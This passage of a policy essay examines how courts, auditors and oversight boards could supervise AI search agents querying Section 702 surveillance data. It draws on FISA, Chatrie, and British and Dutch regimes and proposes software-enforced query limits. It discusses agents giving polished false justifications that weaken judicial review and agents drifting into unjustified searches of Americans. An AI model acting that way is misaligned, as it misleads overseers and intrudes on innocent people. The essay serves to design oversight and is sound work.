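In ordinary criminal cases this might not matter much, because courts generally ask whether the facts justify a search and ignore the officer's motive. If the invoice is real and the agent had it before requesting the search, the invoice can support the request whatever prompted it. But the standard for querying Section 702 data includes purpose, so a false account of why the agent wants the search could hide a failure to meet that standard. It would also hide a pattern, such as an agent that tends to pick companies owned by members of one ethnic group and finds a different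 respectable reason each time.

Well-written requests could also make human review less effective. Utah judges spent more than twice as long on applications they denied, which suggests that visible problems prompted a closer look. An AI system can easily fix the vague passages, contradictions and missing addresses that might make a judge stop. If a developer trained the system on which requests judges had approved, it would also learn what kind of writing they prefer, which could improve the requests or only their wording.

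A judge should therefore give little weight to the model's explanation and more to the documents. The application could link each factual statement to a message the AI agent had already retrieved, much as the Woods Procedures require human agents to document theirs. The analyst could swear to the search's purpose, because the law can punish a person, but not a model, for lying under oath. The analyst would have to read the cited messages before swearing, which would take time that the AI agent was supposed to save.

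### AI help for judges

Judges could use AI systems too. A model could check whether the cited messages support the claims in the application, compare the request with earlier ones about the same person, and point out where the factual support is weak. Most of this is tedious work that busy people skip, and the model's mistakes are fairly easy to check because the judge can read the messages.

Even with this help, judges could not approve every query. They would have to decide each of the 1,482,600 queries in nine seconds to finish in the two judge-years that 7,413 requests need. If software cleared 90 percent of the queries and judges spent 30 minutes on each of the rest, the work would still take 41 judge-years. Reducing that to about four would require the software to clear 99 of every 100 queries, which would in practice make the software the approver.

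The law might not allow software to approve search requests. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court held that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and able to decide whether there is probable cause. It let city court clerks who were not lawyers issue some arrest warrants, so the approver does not have to be a judge. But the clerks were people who worked for a court, and the Court did not decide whether software could take their place.

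Neutrality would also be a practical problem. If the agency and the court used the same model, or two models trained on similar data, the court's model might find the agency's reasoning convincing for the same mistaken reasons that the agency's model did. The court would need to choose its own system, test it on requests with known flaws, including omissions, and run it on computers that the agencies don't control.

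Human checks on the reviewer's work can also fail. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to help draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors. Both judges had issued the rulings before their offices finished the usual checks. A judge who handles dozens of requests a day would be tempted to trust a summary that is usually right.

The court's model would be most useful arguing against the request. It could search everything the agent had retrieved for evidence that the American was innocent, or that the agent had settled on the person before it had a reason. In the chip example, it might find the manager's joke about lying to Reyes. A judge could then refuse the order, or first allow a search of Bellmar's mail with other people. The court's outside lawyers do something similar in its larger cases, but there are too few of them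 to handle thousands of searches.

To do this, the court's model would have to read many private messages, including those of Americans the agency never asked to search for. That would be a further intrusion, but a smaller one than a mistaken search, provided the model outputs only what is relevant to the request and the court deletes the rest.

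## Audits and oversight boards after the search

Whoever approves a search does so before anyone knows what it will return. Auditors later check how people used the permission, working almost entirely from records. These checks are now fairly thorough for one kind of search, a logged query that the FBI itself has identified as being about an American.

### From the log to the court

When an FBI employee runs such a query, the bureau's system saves the search term, the date, the employee's name and the written reason. Seven auditors in the FBI's Inspection Division review all the new records every week, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division do a separate weekly review of logs the FBI sends them, though the law allows 180 days. Before 2023 the division reviewed only samples, generally 90 days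 of queries from selected field offices, and some small offices went four years between reviews.

Auditors who find a query that may have broken the rules tell the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department, which reports violations to the FISA court. The employee who ran the search can explain it and supply more facts. Deliberate misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest, goes to internal investigators, and the FBI immediately cuts off the employee's access to FISA data. Careless errors lead to retraining, and several within 24 months can lead to reassignment. Anyone who carelessly approves an improper query also faces penalties.

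The court relies on these reports in its yearly review of Section 702. It normally has to rule within 60 days of the government's filing, and it has no investigators of its own.

### What an error rate measures

In its March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court cited 171 errors in 19,364 audited FBI queries, or 0.88 percent. It also cited an audit result of 31 errors in 4,732 queries, or 0.66 percent. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in April 2026 that 98.66 percent of searches about Americans between April 2024 and April 2025 followed all the rules, and 99.3 percent met the query standard itself (purpose, factual basis and tailoring). About half of the failures must therefore have involved some other requirement, such as getting approval first.

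These rates are low, but an "error" can be almost anything from a typing mistake to an abuse. Forgetting to add a first name when searching for a common surname is an error, and so is searching for a neighbor out of spite. The rate weights both equally and does not reflect how many private messages each search exposed. Batch jobs distort it further, because one bad term makes every query in the batch an error.

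The rates also don't explain changes in what the FBI searches for. Its searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The bureau attributed the increase to operational need and growing familiarity with the rules, but had not formally studied it. The increase deserves an explanation even if every search was proper.

Several bodies have endorsed the improvement in the FBI's searches, but their findings are not independent. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025, from reports by the National Security Division and the FBI, that the FBI no longer seemed to be running improper searches on a wide scale. The court relied on the division's reviews, and the board's staff relied on the division, the inspector general and the court. If the division's audits missed something, the other bodies probably missed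 it too.

If an FBI employee wrongly marks an American as a foreigner, a query about that person needs no advance approval and falls outside the full audit. Someone would have to find the query in a sample.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a fraction *p* of all queries break the rules, and an auditor reads *n* of them at random. The chance that any one query is proper is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are proper is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one violation is whatever remains:

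$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At the court's violation rate of 0.88 percent, an auditor who reads 100 queries has a 59 percent chance of finding a violation, and one who reads 338 has a 95 percent chance. Rare abuses are much harder to catch. If one query in 10,000 is an employee looking up a former partner, a sample of 338 has about a 3 percent chance of including one. A 95 percent chance would require reading about 30,000 queries, more than the 19,364 queries in the court's figure.

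The formula assumes that every query is in the pool being sampled and that violations are scattered through it. The first assumption failed for the FBI's participant filter because searches made with it weren't recorded. Agents could have misused the filter every day without a single violation appearing among the logged queries, in which case *p* would be zero and the formula would give zero for any *n*.

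Violations also cluster. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 percent of the FBI queries that reviewers checked were improper. Without the mistakes of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, the rate would have been 1.61 percent. The division usually samples twenty to thirty field offices, so whether it visited that analyst's office could have changed the FBI's apparent rate of improper queries about threefold.

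Clustered errors can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose an agency has 50 search systems of equal size, and a fault in one makes half its queries improper while the other 49 make no mistakes. The overall error rate is 1 percent. If an auditor reads 100 queries from each of ten systems, a formula that treats errors as independent would give a 99.996 percent chance of catching the problem. The real chance is about 20 percent, because the auditor will almost certainly see the fault if the bad system is among the ten but cannot see it otherwise. Reading a few queries from every system would work much better.

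### A board that can only report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whole programs. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. They may not hold another job in the executive branch. They can read classified records and interview officials, and they report to the president and Congress. They cannot stop a search, punish anyone or order an agency to change its rules, so their influence depends on what others do with their reports. In 2014, for example, a majority found that the NSA's phone-records program had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended bulk collection the following year.

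The board has come close to examining automated searching at least once, in a classified study of XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching and analyzing internet communications that Edward Snowden's disclosures made public in 2013. It completed the study under Adam Klein, then its chairman, who later testified against requiring court orders for queries. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, objected in a statement released in 2021 that the board had described the program more than it had evaluated it, and had left the tool's algorithmic analysis unexamined. Because the study was secret, outsiders had little to check his account against. The omission he described is important because members who ask only who may use a tool, and under what authority, can miss what the software does with messages before an analyst looks at them.

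The board's last vote on Section 702 searches split along party lines. In September 2023 its three Democratic members, LeBlanc, Edward Felten and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, recommended that Congress require the FISA court's approval for US-person queries. For foreign-intelligence searches, the judge would have applied the agencies' existing standard rather than probable cause, so the proposal would mainly have changed who made the decision. It would have avoided much of the objection that investigators cannot show probable cause early in a case, but not the objection about delay. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, opposed it, arguing that it would hinder legitimate searches. Congress did not adopt it.

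### The loss of the quorum

On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official told LeBlanc and Felten by email to resign within two days or lose their positions. They refused, and the administration fired them. It also fired Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit that followed (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Only Williams remained, leaving the board short of the three members it needs for a quorum.

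The lawsuit went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had taken away the NSA's power to approve its own phone-records searches when he sat on the FISA court in 2009. The law that established the board does not expressly limit the president's power to fire its members. Walton ruled in May 2025 that the law implied such a limit because Congress had designed the board as an independent body of experts. An appeals court suspended the ruling on July 1. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* summarizes the appeals court's reasoning that the president can fire such officials at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and that this statute does not.

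The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The board's case still seemed to be open in mid-November, when the Brennan Center published James's (2026) argument for the fired members, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

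Their best remaining argument is probably that the board only reviews and advises. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported that the same appeals court upheld the firing of two other officials in December 2025 because their agencies exercised executive power. A board that can't order anyone to do anything is arguably different. But this does not address the July 2025 objection that Congress never wrote a limit on removal into the statute.

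Winning the case might not restore the quorum. Felten could have stayed no later than January 29, 2026, which has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would give the board only two members unless the Senate had confirmed someone new.

### What the staff could do alone

The board's staff were able to keep working on their April 2026 report on Section 702 because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, a month before the firings, and had adopted a policy that October for periods without a quorum. The agencies briefed the staff, who persuaded them to declassify some facts and gave Congress a longer classified version of the report. Much of what the public knows about the FBI's current auditing comes from the staff's work.

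No quorum voted on the 2026 report. In 2023, Congress could compare the majority's argument with the dissent and see where informed people disagreed. The 2026 report names only one member, Williams, who was in the minority in 2023, and it does not revisit the question of court orders. A single member probably could not start a new study of how agencies use AI to search Section 702 data.

The report was also out of date on an important point, because the staff analyzed the procedures the court approved in 2025 and published on April 2, 2026, sixteen days after the court's next ruling. They judged that the privacy risks of the FBI's participant filter were probably minimal. The ruling, which is still secret, reportedly found the filter problem at other agencies too, and a senator has said that the court "found major compliance problems", according to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling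 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* concluded that the staff had left little doubt about the administration's good faith in carrying out the 2024 reforms, but the staff said only that the early signs were encouraging and that it was too soon to assess the reforms fully.

Members of Congress could provide some of the missing oversight. Since 2024, party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees have had the right to attend FISA court proceedings. The Justice Department's rules forbid observers to take notes, limit what they may discuss with colleagues and exclude them from parts of the hearings. In November 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the Attorney General to object to these rules.

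### Auditing a search agent's run

The FBI's current audits are manageable because there are few searches to read. The FBI searched 7,413 US-person terms in 2025, or about 20 a week for each of the seven Inspection Division auditors. If a search agent handled 7,413 questions a year and ran 200 queries on each, every auditor would get about 4,100 queries a week and have 35 seconds for each in a 40-hour week. If the auditors read only queries that named an American, and there were ten per question, they would have about 12 minutes for each.

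Twelve minutes may be enough to read a query, but an agent's query often makes no sense on its own. In the chip example, query 10 searched for Dana Reyes's email address. An auditor who saw only that record might accept the stated reason, "named on an invoice for restricted chips." To check it, the auditor would need the invoice, which query 8 returned, and would then want to know why the agent was looking at that invoice number. The trail goes back through queries 7 and 6 to query 2, which the analyst's question prompted.

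The alternative is to judge the run as a whole, like a batch job, so that one improper query makes the whole run a violation. By the sampling formula, if each query had the FBI's 0.88 percent chance of being improper, 10 percent of 12-query runs would contain at least one error, and 83 percent of 200-query runs would. Auditors would have to mark most long runs as violations and could no longer use the label to identify the serious ones. A rule that counted each query separately would be too lenient. An agent that ran 199 harmless queries and one unjustified search for an American would have an error rate of 0.5 percent, lower than the FBI's.

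A better unit to audit is the chain of queries behind each search for an American. For query 10, the auditor would read queries 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 and ask whether each step had a basis in what came before. The auditor would skip the other seven, so the work would depend on how many Americans the agent searched for and how many steps it took to reach them. Queries 5, 9 and 12, which name nobody, would need separate sampling.

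The auditor should also compare the end of the chain with the original question. Suppose the agent had read Reyes's emails, learned that she was getting divorced, searched for her husband to see whether the couple needed money, and then searched for his business partner. Each step follows from the one before it, but the analyst had asked who helped Kestrin Devices get chips. An auditor who checked only the individual links could approve the whole chain, even though the agent had ended up searching through a family's private life.

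The fields in the FBI's current log do not allow any of this. The system would have to save the messages and record which one prompted each query, because an auditor who ran it again might not get the same queries.

Penalties need rethinking too, because the FBI's system relies on people fearing for their jobs. The bureau could still hold the analyst and the approver responsible, but retraining the analyst would not fix a model that misreads the rules. Everyone who used the model would get the same kind of mistake, much as one confused analyst produced most of the FBI's errors in early 2024. Because the mistakes would be consistent, auditors could give the agent test requests designed to mislead it, such as one involving an American who appears in the messages only as a victim, and learn how it behaves for all its users at once. They cannot do this with a workforce.

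Even with weekly audits, a faulty agent that handled 7,413 questions a year and ran 200 queries for each could run about 28,500 queries before its first review. In 2024, Congress asked for a study of whether the FBI could monitor compliance in close to real time. In May 2025, ODNI concluded that the bureau lacked the resources to do so within a year.

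## Warrants and approvals for searches that unfold in stages

An approver can't be given a list of a search agent's later queries at the start, and auditors read them too late to stop them. Other staged searches pose the same problem. American warrants for phone location data approve a procedure and leave the later choices to police officers. Britain requires a second warrant partway through some searches, and the Netherlands now carries out some of its oversight during an operation instead of before it.

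### Geofence warrants

A geofence warrant starts with a place instead of a suspect. Police who know where and when a crime happened ask a technology company for data on every phone that was nearby, then try to identify the users. Most of these warrants went to Google, whose Location History service recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

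Google and law enforcement officials worked out a three-step procedure for answering them. The best-known example is the warrant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, so the police asked a magistrate for a warrant covering a circle with a radius of 150 meters. The magistrate approved all three steps at once:

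| Step | What Google handed over | Phones | Who chose the phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle during one hour, without names | 19 | Nobody individually; the warrant set the area and the hour |
| 2 | Locations anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 | Police officers |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | Police officers |

As with the court-approved seeds in the phone program, the approver saw only the starting point. For steps two and three, the warrant's only guidance was that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the robbery. One of the three names was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after he left the bank.

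### How the courts split over Chatrie's warrant

Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the location data. The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional because the police lacked probable cause for each person in a busy area of more than 70,000 square meters. He admitted the evidence anyway because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, then held that no search had taken place because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of data with Google. The full court reheard the case, split 7 to 7 on that question, and left the trial judge's decision in place.

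The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further. In 2024 it held that the Fourth Amendment "categorically prohibited" geofence warrants, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The court objected mainly to the first step, in which Google had to search the records of hundreds of millions of users to find the few who were nearby, although the police had not named anybody. The same objection would apply to semantic search, which scores every message in a database, and to most keyword searches, because software has to read everything to build the index. The objection may therefore be too broad. Orin Kerr's test, which looks at the information that reaches a person, would count only the 19 phones.

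On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the officers "conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired Chatrie's location data from Google". In a majority opinion that five justices supported, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phones' locations, even when the police obtain only two hours of data or a company holds it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the majority's privacy test.

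The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit to determine whether each step met the requirements of probable cause and particular description, and whether the officers' good faith would make the evidence admissible anyway. The Fifth Circuit's ban therefore presumably still applies in its three states, and the justices have not settled what a valid staged warrant would look like.

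Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps violated the Fourth Amendment, because the warrant gave no criteria for choosing phones and did not require officers to narrow the list. The officers first asked for the additional data on all 19 phones and the identities of their users, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Even the list of nine phones was arguably too long, because the data for three of them showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

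The government answered that there was probable cause to believe Google's data would help solve the crime, and that the officers' discretion was reasonable. Investigators are usually better placed than a magistrate to judge which movements look suspicious. But the officers' first request suggests that they would not have narrowed the list on their own. Google provided the check at the second step, and an intelligence agency that searches its own database has no outside company to refuse a request.

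Geofence warrants to Google for Location History have largely ended because Google began storing the data on users' own devices in July 2025. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### What a staged warrant could offer a search agent

Even if the Fourth Circuit upholds Chatrie's warrant, its reasoning may not apply well to search agents. A geofence search narrows, so everyone the police identified at step three was already on the list at step one. A search agent expands its search as it goes, and in the chip example it came across Dana Reyes only at query 8.

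Jackson's complaint about missing criteria suggests a middle course between approving the analyst's question and approving every query. A judge could let the agent follow a company only if a message connected it with a delivery of chips to Kestrin Devices, and a person only if a document about such a delivery named them. Bellmar Freight and Reyes would qualify, but Reyes's husband would not, even if the couple seemed short of money. An auditor could then check each step against these criteria instead of deciding afterwards what would have been reasonable.

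However, the judge would have to guess beforehand what the evidence would look like. A message such as "put my brother's firm on the forms instead" mentions neither chips nor Kestrin, so a strict criterion would stop the agent from pursuing it. The analyst would need a way to ask for an exception.

*Chatrie* leaves open whether an agency conducts a search when it queries messages it already holds. Agron Hasbajrami's lawyers could point out that the justices refused to exempt a small amount of data that officials had selected from an enormous collection. The government would reply that it lawfully collected the messages itself, whereas Google collected the data in *Chatrie*.

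### Categories of search terms in European law

European judges have considered more directly how to approve search terms that nobody can list in advance. Civil-liberties groups and others challenged Britain's bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency takes traffic from internet cables and uses software to pick out messages for analysts. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, ruled on the challenge in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The ruling does not bind the United States.

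The judges allowed bulk interception but required an independent body to approve each operation at the outset, when the agency defines its object and scope. They also required supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. Britain's old system failed because a government minister approved the warrants.

It also failed in two ways that concern search terms, which the judgment calls "selectors". The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an agency may be unable to include every selector in its application, because it uses a great many and needs to change them. But the approval must at least identify the categories of selectors. Someone inside the agency must also approve each "strong selector", such as an identifiable person's email address, before it is used and after a "separate and objective verification" of the reasons for it. The Court found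 that British warrant applications had not included the categories and that selectors tied to individuals had not gone through prior internal approval.

In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, some of the judges argued that internal approval was not enough for selectors tied to identifiable people. They also warned that prior approval cannot protect anyone if the criteria for it are vague.

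The European rule is stricter than the American one in that it protects identifiable people of any nationality. Under it, the agent in the chip example would have to stop before query 7, which uses the email address of Bellmar's foreign shipping manager, as well as before the searches for Reyes. The approver could still work for the agency, as the FBI's lawyers do.

Categories are less useful for searches by meaning. An application could easily describe "names of companies and part numbers connected with chip exports", which would cover queries 1 to 4 and 6. For query 9, which looks for messages similar to one the agent has already found, the category would be something like "messages resembling an earlier result". That would give the approver almost no idea whose messages the agent would read.

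### Britain's second warrant

The Grand Chamber was judging a system that Britain had already replaced with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under the Act, a Secretary of State (a senior government minister) issues a bulk interception warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it before it takes effect. The warrant lasts six months unless they renew it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) explained in its 2017 report that a bulk warrant, unlike a targeted one, does not have to name a person or a set of premises.

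The warrant instead specifies *operational purposes*, which must be more detailed than "national security". Analysts may examine the collected material only when necessary for one of those purposes. This somewhat resembles Section 702's yearly certification, in that the judge approves the reasons for searching and the agency's staff choose the search terms.

Analysts need a *targeted examination warrant* before they use search terms to find the content of communications of somebody they know is in Britain. This warrant also requires approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner. The search must be necessary and proportionate, but the agency does not have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign agent. This avoids much of the American objection that investigators cannot show probable cause early in a case.

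IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the numbers:

| Warrants in 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |
| Examination of intercepted material | 104 | 0 |
| Bulk equipment interference (hacking) | 29 | 0 |
| Examination of material from hacking | 105 | 0 |

Despite the absence of refusals, the commissioners do question applications. Across all the powers they oversee, they refused 13 applications and asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which the applicants resolved with more information or a revised request. As with the FISA court's figures, a count of refusals leaves out problems that applicants fix before a decision.

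Britain's 104 examination warrants for intercepted messages cannot be compared directly with the 7,413 US-person terms that the FBI searched in 2025, because one warrant can cover a group of people and many search terms. Britain requires approval from outside the agency before analysts search for the content of a resident's messages, a version of a rule that Congress narrowly rejected in 2024.

The examination warrant has the same gap as the American proposals. If Reyes lived in Leeds, query 10 would need an examination warrant, but query 8, the invoice search that first returned her mail, would not. The warrant is also required only for content, so the agent could trace whom she contacted without it.

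As a further safeguard for journalists, the commissioner must now approve any selection of bulk material intended to identify confidential journalistic material or sources. The Grand Chamber had found the old protection for this material insufficient.

British inspectors examine searches as well as warrants. According to IPCO's *Bulk powers*, its inspections have examined the agencies' search criteria in detail since 2020. In 2024 the office also defined which AI systems it oversees, including tools that help to apply to use a power, carry out an authorized operation or analyze the data it produces. Inspectors pay particular attention to AI that could increase the scale, speed or depth of an intrusion. The 2024 report describes this framework but does not assess any agency's system.

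### The Dutch approval board

Dutch law goes further than American or British law in requiring separate approval for some automated analysis. Under Article 50 of the country's 2017 intelligence law, the services need this approval to run automated analysis on metadata (facts about messages, such as sender and time) from bulk interception. The FISA court, by contrast, treats machine work that only prepares data as outside the query rules.

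Approval has two stages. A minister must first agree to the request from the civilian service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD). The request then goes to the TIB, an independent board with two members who have long experience in the judiciary and one who has technical expertise. The board checks whether the use of the power is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. If the board finds that the minister should not have agreed, the service may not go ahead. Approvals usually last three months. In an emergency, a minister can give permission orally and the board reviews it afterwards.

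These rules cover hacking, wiretaps and other powers as well as automated analysis. In its annual report for 2025, the TIB counted 4,615 requests, about 89 a week, and said it handled about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's approval. The board had 17 people at the end of the year. The number of requests was about three-fifths of the FBI's 7,413 US-person terms, which supports the earlier estimate that a few full-time judges could review searches at that volume.

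The board found 206 requests (4.5 percent) unlawful. The services revised nearly 70 percent of these and then obtained approval. Some of the original failures were avoidable, such as missing information or an incomplete description of the intrusion. More than half involved proportionality.

The board and the services repeatedly disagreed about "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat but may hold information about somebody who does. The board requires a stronger justification for using intrusive powers on them, and the services often wanted to do so more widely than it thought acceptable. Reyes would be a non-target if Bellmar had lied to her about the buyer. Under the Dutch approach, the board considers how much intrusion an innocent person should have to accept. A probable cause test can overlook this if her mail is likely to contain evidence against someone else.

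### Why the Dutch moved some control into the operation

The services complained that the 2017 law hampered them, especially against foreign hackers. In a letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) recalled their argument that they needed more speed and agility. The problem was real, because a hacker can switch servers in minutes and the board's review can take days.

A temporary law took effect on July 1, 2024, for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs. In several places it replaced the board's prior approval with supervision by the CTIVD, the committee that oversees the services, while an operation is under way. One change lets a service add a target's newly discovered identifiers to a hacking or wiretap operation. The head of the service notifies the CTIVD, which can order the service to stop or to delete the data. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's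 highest administrative court.

This rule would suit part of an agent's work. If the agent had permission to search for Bellmar's shipping manager and found that he used a second email address, it could add the address and report it. Reyes is a new person, so the agent would still need prior approval to search for her.

The same law would also have moved control over automated analysis of bulk metadata to the CTIVD, but the services have not used that provision. In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) attributed this to a disagreement among the board, the committee and the services about the scope of the rule in Article 50, but did not describe the competing interpretations. American lawyers have similarly disagreed about which machine operations count as queries, and in both countries the approver's authority depends on the answer.

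### What the Dutch results show so far

Dutch officials reviewed the temporary law in December 2025 but had little experience with it. In questions that the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, published in April, members of the GroenLinks-PvdA group objected that the services had hardly used important parts of the law. The main reason for the delay was that the CTIVD lacked the office space and staff for its new work, so it could supervise fully only from October 1, 2025. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the board had refused to assess requests under the law unless the CTIVD could supervise the operations.

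In 2025 only 70 requests, 1.5 percent of the total, used the temporary law. The board saw no significant additional intelligence from the hacking operations under that law, but considered the evidence too limited for a full judgment.

The law was meant to make operations faster, but it also lengthened some reviews, because ministers could now appeal and the board had to write longer decisions that covered every legal element. In one case, the board expected to reject an application to continue an operation that had run for years. It suggested that the service apply under the older law instead, and then approved that application.

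Before starting full interception of a cable, the services sample its traffic to see what it carries. The temporary law removed the requirement to justify sampling each channel separately, and in 2025 the services sampled more streams and more kinds of streams. The TIB remained concerned that cable interception produced too little useful intelligence for the intrusion involved. The change in the law may have been justified, but the increase in sampling suggests that the old requirement had been limiting collection.

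The CTIVD had not used its power to order a service to stop or delete anything. It said that milder interventions had worked and that the threat of an order made them effective. That is plausible, but the CTIVD has had full coverage for only two months and cannot offer much evidence. Dutch officials plan to combine approval and supervision in a single body under a new law, which they expect in the summer of 2028.

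In September 2025 the committee also announced an exploratory inquiry into how the two services use AI and automated analysis, according to the CTIVD's annual report. The committee will estimate the risks to citizens' rights and then decide whether to examine the legality of particular uses.

### Comparing the systems

| System | What the approver approves | Who approves | When approval must be renewed |
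|---|---|---|---|
| US geofence warrant, as in *Chatrie* | An area, a time and a three-step procedure | A magistrate once; officers choose at steps two and three | No renewal; a new search needs a new warrant |
| European minimum for bulk interception | The operation's scope and categories of search terms | An independent body; also an internal approver for terms tied to a person | National law must limit the duration |
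| British bulk warrant | Bulk collection and the purposes for examining it | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | Every six months |
| British examination warrant | Searching for the content of messages of people in Britain | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | Every six months |
| Dutch approval under the 2017 law | Use of an intrusive power, including some automated analysis | A minister, then the TIB | Usually every three months |
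| Dutch 2024 law, for a target's new identifiers | Additions to an approved operation | The head of the service, under the CTIVD's supervision | With the operation itself |

Most renewal periods are designed for operations that last months. A search agent could read thousands of messages and finish long before the first renewal date. Its approval would have to expire on an event during the search, such as the agent reaching a new person or taking a set number of steps from the original question. The British examination warrant already works partly this way, because it is needed when an analyst turns to somebody in Britain.

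Speed also makes it hard to supervise an operation while it is running. The CTIVD can intervene in a hacking operation that continues for weeks, but an agent's run could be over before anyone read the notification. The committee could still order the service to delete the results. To comply, the service would need to know which summaries, labels and later queries the agent had based on them.

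## Enforcing a court's limits in software

No supervisor can read notifications as fast as a search agent runs queries, but a program can check each query before it reaches the data. A common answer to the speed problem is therefore to have a judge approve the scope of an investigation once and have the database block every query outside it. The hard part is then drafting the scope, because software can enforce only limits written precisely enough to test.

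### An order for the chip search

Suppose the law let a FISA court judge approve the analyst's investigation of Kestrin Devices in this way. The order might have these terms:

| Limit | What the order allows | How the database checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | "Kestrin Devices", spellings of Kestrin that differ by one letter, and the part numbers of five restricted chips | Compares each term with the list |
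| Data and dates | Section 702 messages from January 2025 to June 2026 | Adds these conditions to every query |
| New terms | Only terms that appear in a message returned earlier under the same order | Looks for the term in the saved results |
| Distance | Three steps from a seed, in place of the phone program's hop limit | Counts the steps behind each term |
| Searches by meaning | Two descriptions written into the order, with 20 results each | Compares the wording and cuts off the results |
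| Budget | 30 queries and 600 messages within 14 days | Keeps a running count |
| US persons | No term that identifies an American, or a person of unknown nationality, without fresh approval | Checks names and addresses against what the agency knows |
| Log | Every query, result and refusal | Writes the entry before releasing any results |

A query can pass, fail or stop. It stops when an approver could still allow it, and the agent then has to wait for a decision. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* uses the same three outcomes in its rules for AI agents: *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) calls them allow, deny and ask. The agent's twelve queries would fare as follows:

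| Query | What the agent searches for | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Kestrin Devices, alone and with "GPU" or "accelerator" | Pass | The added words only narrow a seed |
| 3 | Three other spellings of Kestrin | Pass | Each differs by one letter |
| 4 | Part numbers of five restricted chips | Pass | They are seeds |
| 5 | Messages about hiding a shipment's final buyer | Pass | The order contains this description |
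| 6 | Bellmar Freight | Pass | One step, from a result of query 2 |
| 7 | Email address of Bellmar's shipping manager | Pass | Two steps, and the manager works abroad |
| 8 | An invoice number | Pass | Three steps |
| 9 | Messages that resemble the email with the invoice | Fail | It has no written description |
| 10 | Email address of Dana Reyes | Stop | She is American, and her address is four steps away |
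| 11 | Dana Reyes and Bellmar Freight, with "end user" | Stop | It names an American |
| 12 | Messages about payments to sales staff at chip distributors | Fail | The order does not contain this description |

The database has to check every term in a query. Query 11 includes Bellmar Freight, which the agent may search for, so a program that looked for only one approved term would let the query through. The FBI's participant filter had the same fault, because it let users single out an American within results they were allowed to see.

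At query 10 the analyst would read the invoice and submit a sworn application about Reyes. If the judge approved it, Reyes's address would become a new seed and the step count would restart from zero. Stopping for approval only at such points keeps the number of requests manageable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that asking a person to approve every step is impractical, because the requests grow with the number of questions, agent iterations and database calls.

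The rule on new terms would also block names the model remembers from its training. If the agent searched for an American distributor it remembered from an old smuggling case, the query would fail because no message had mentioned the company. But the rule tests only whether a word appears in a message. Bellmar passes because a message about Kestrin names it, and the firm that caters Kestrin's office parties would pass for the same reason. Query 8 also passes, although it returns some of Reyes's mail, because the order limits the search terms but not whose messages come back.

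### A guard in front of the data

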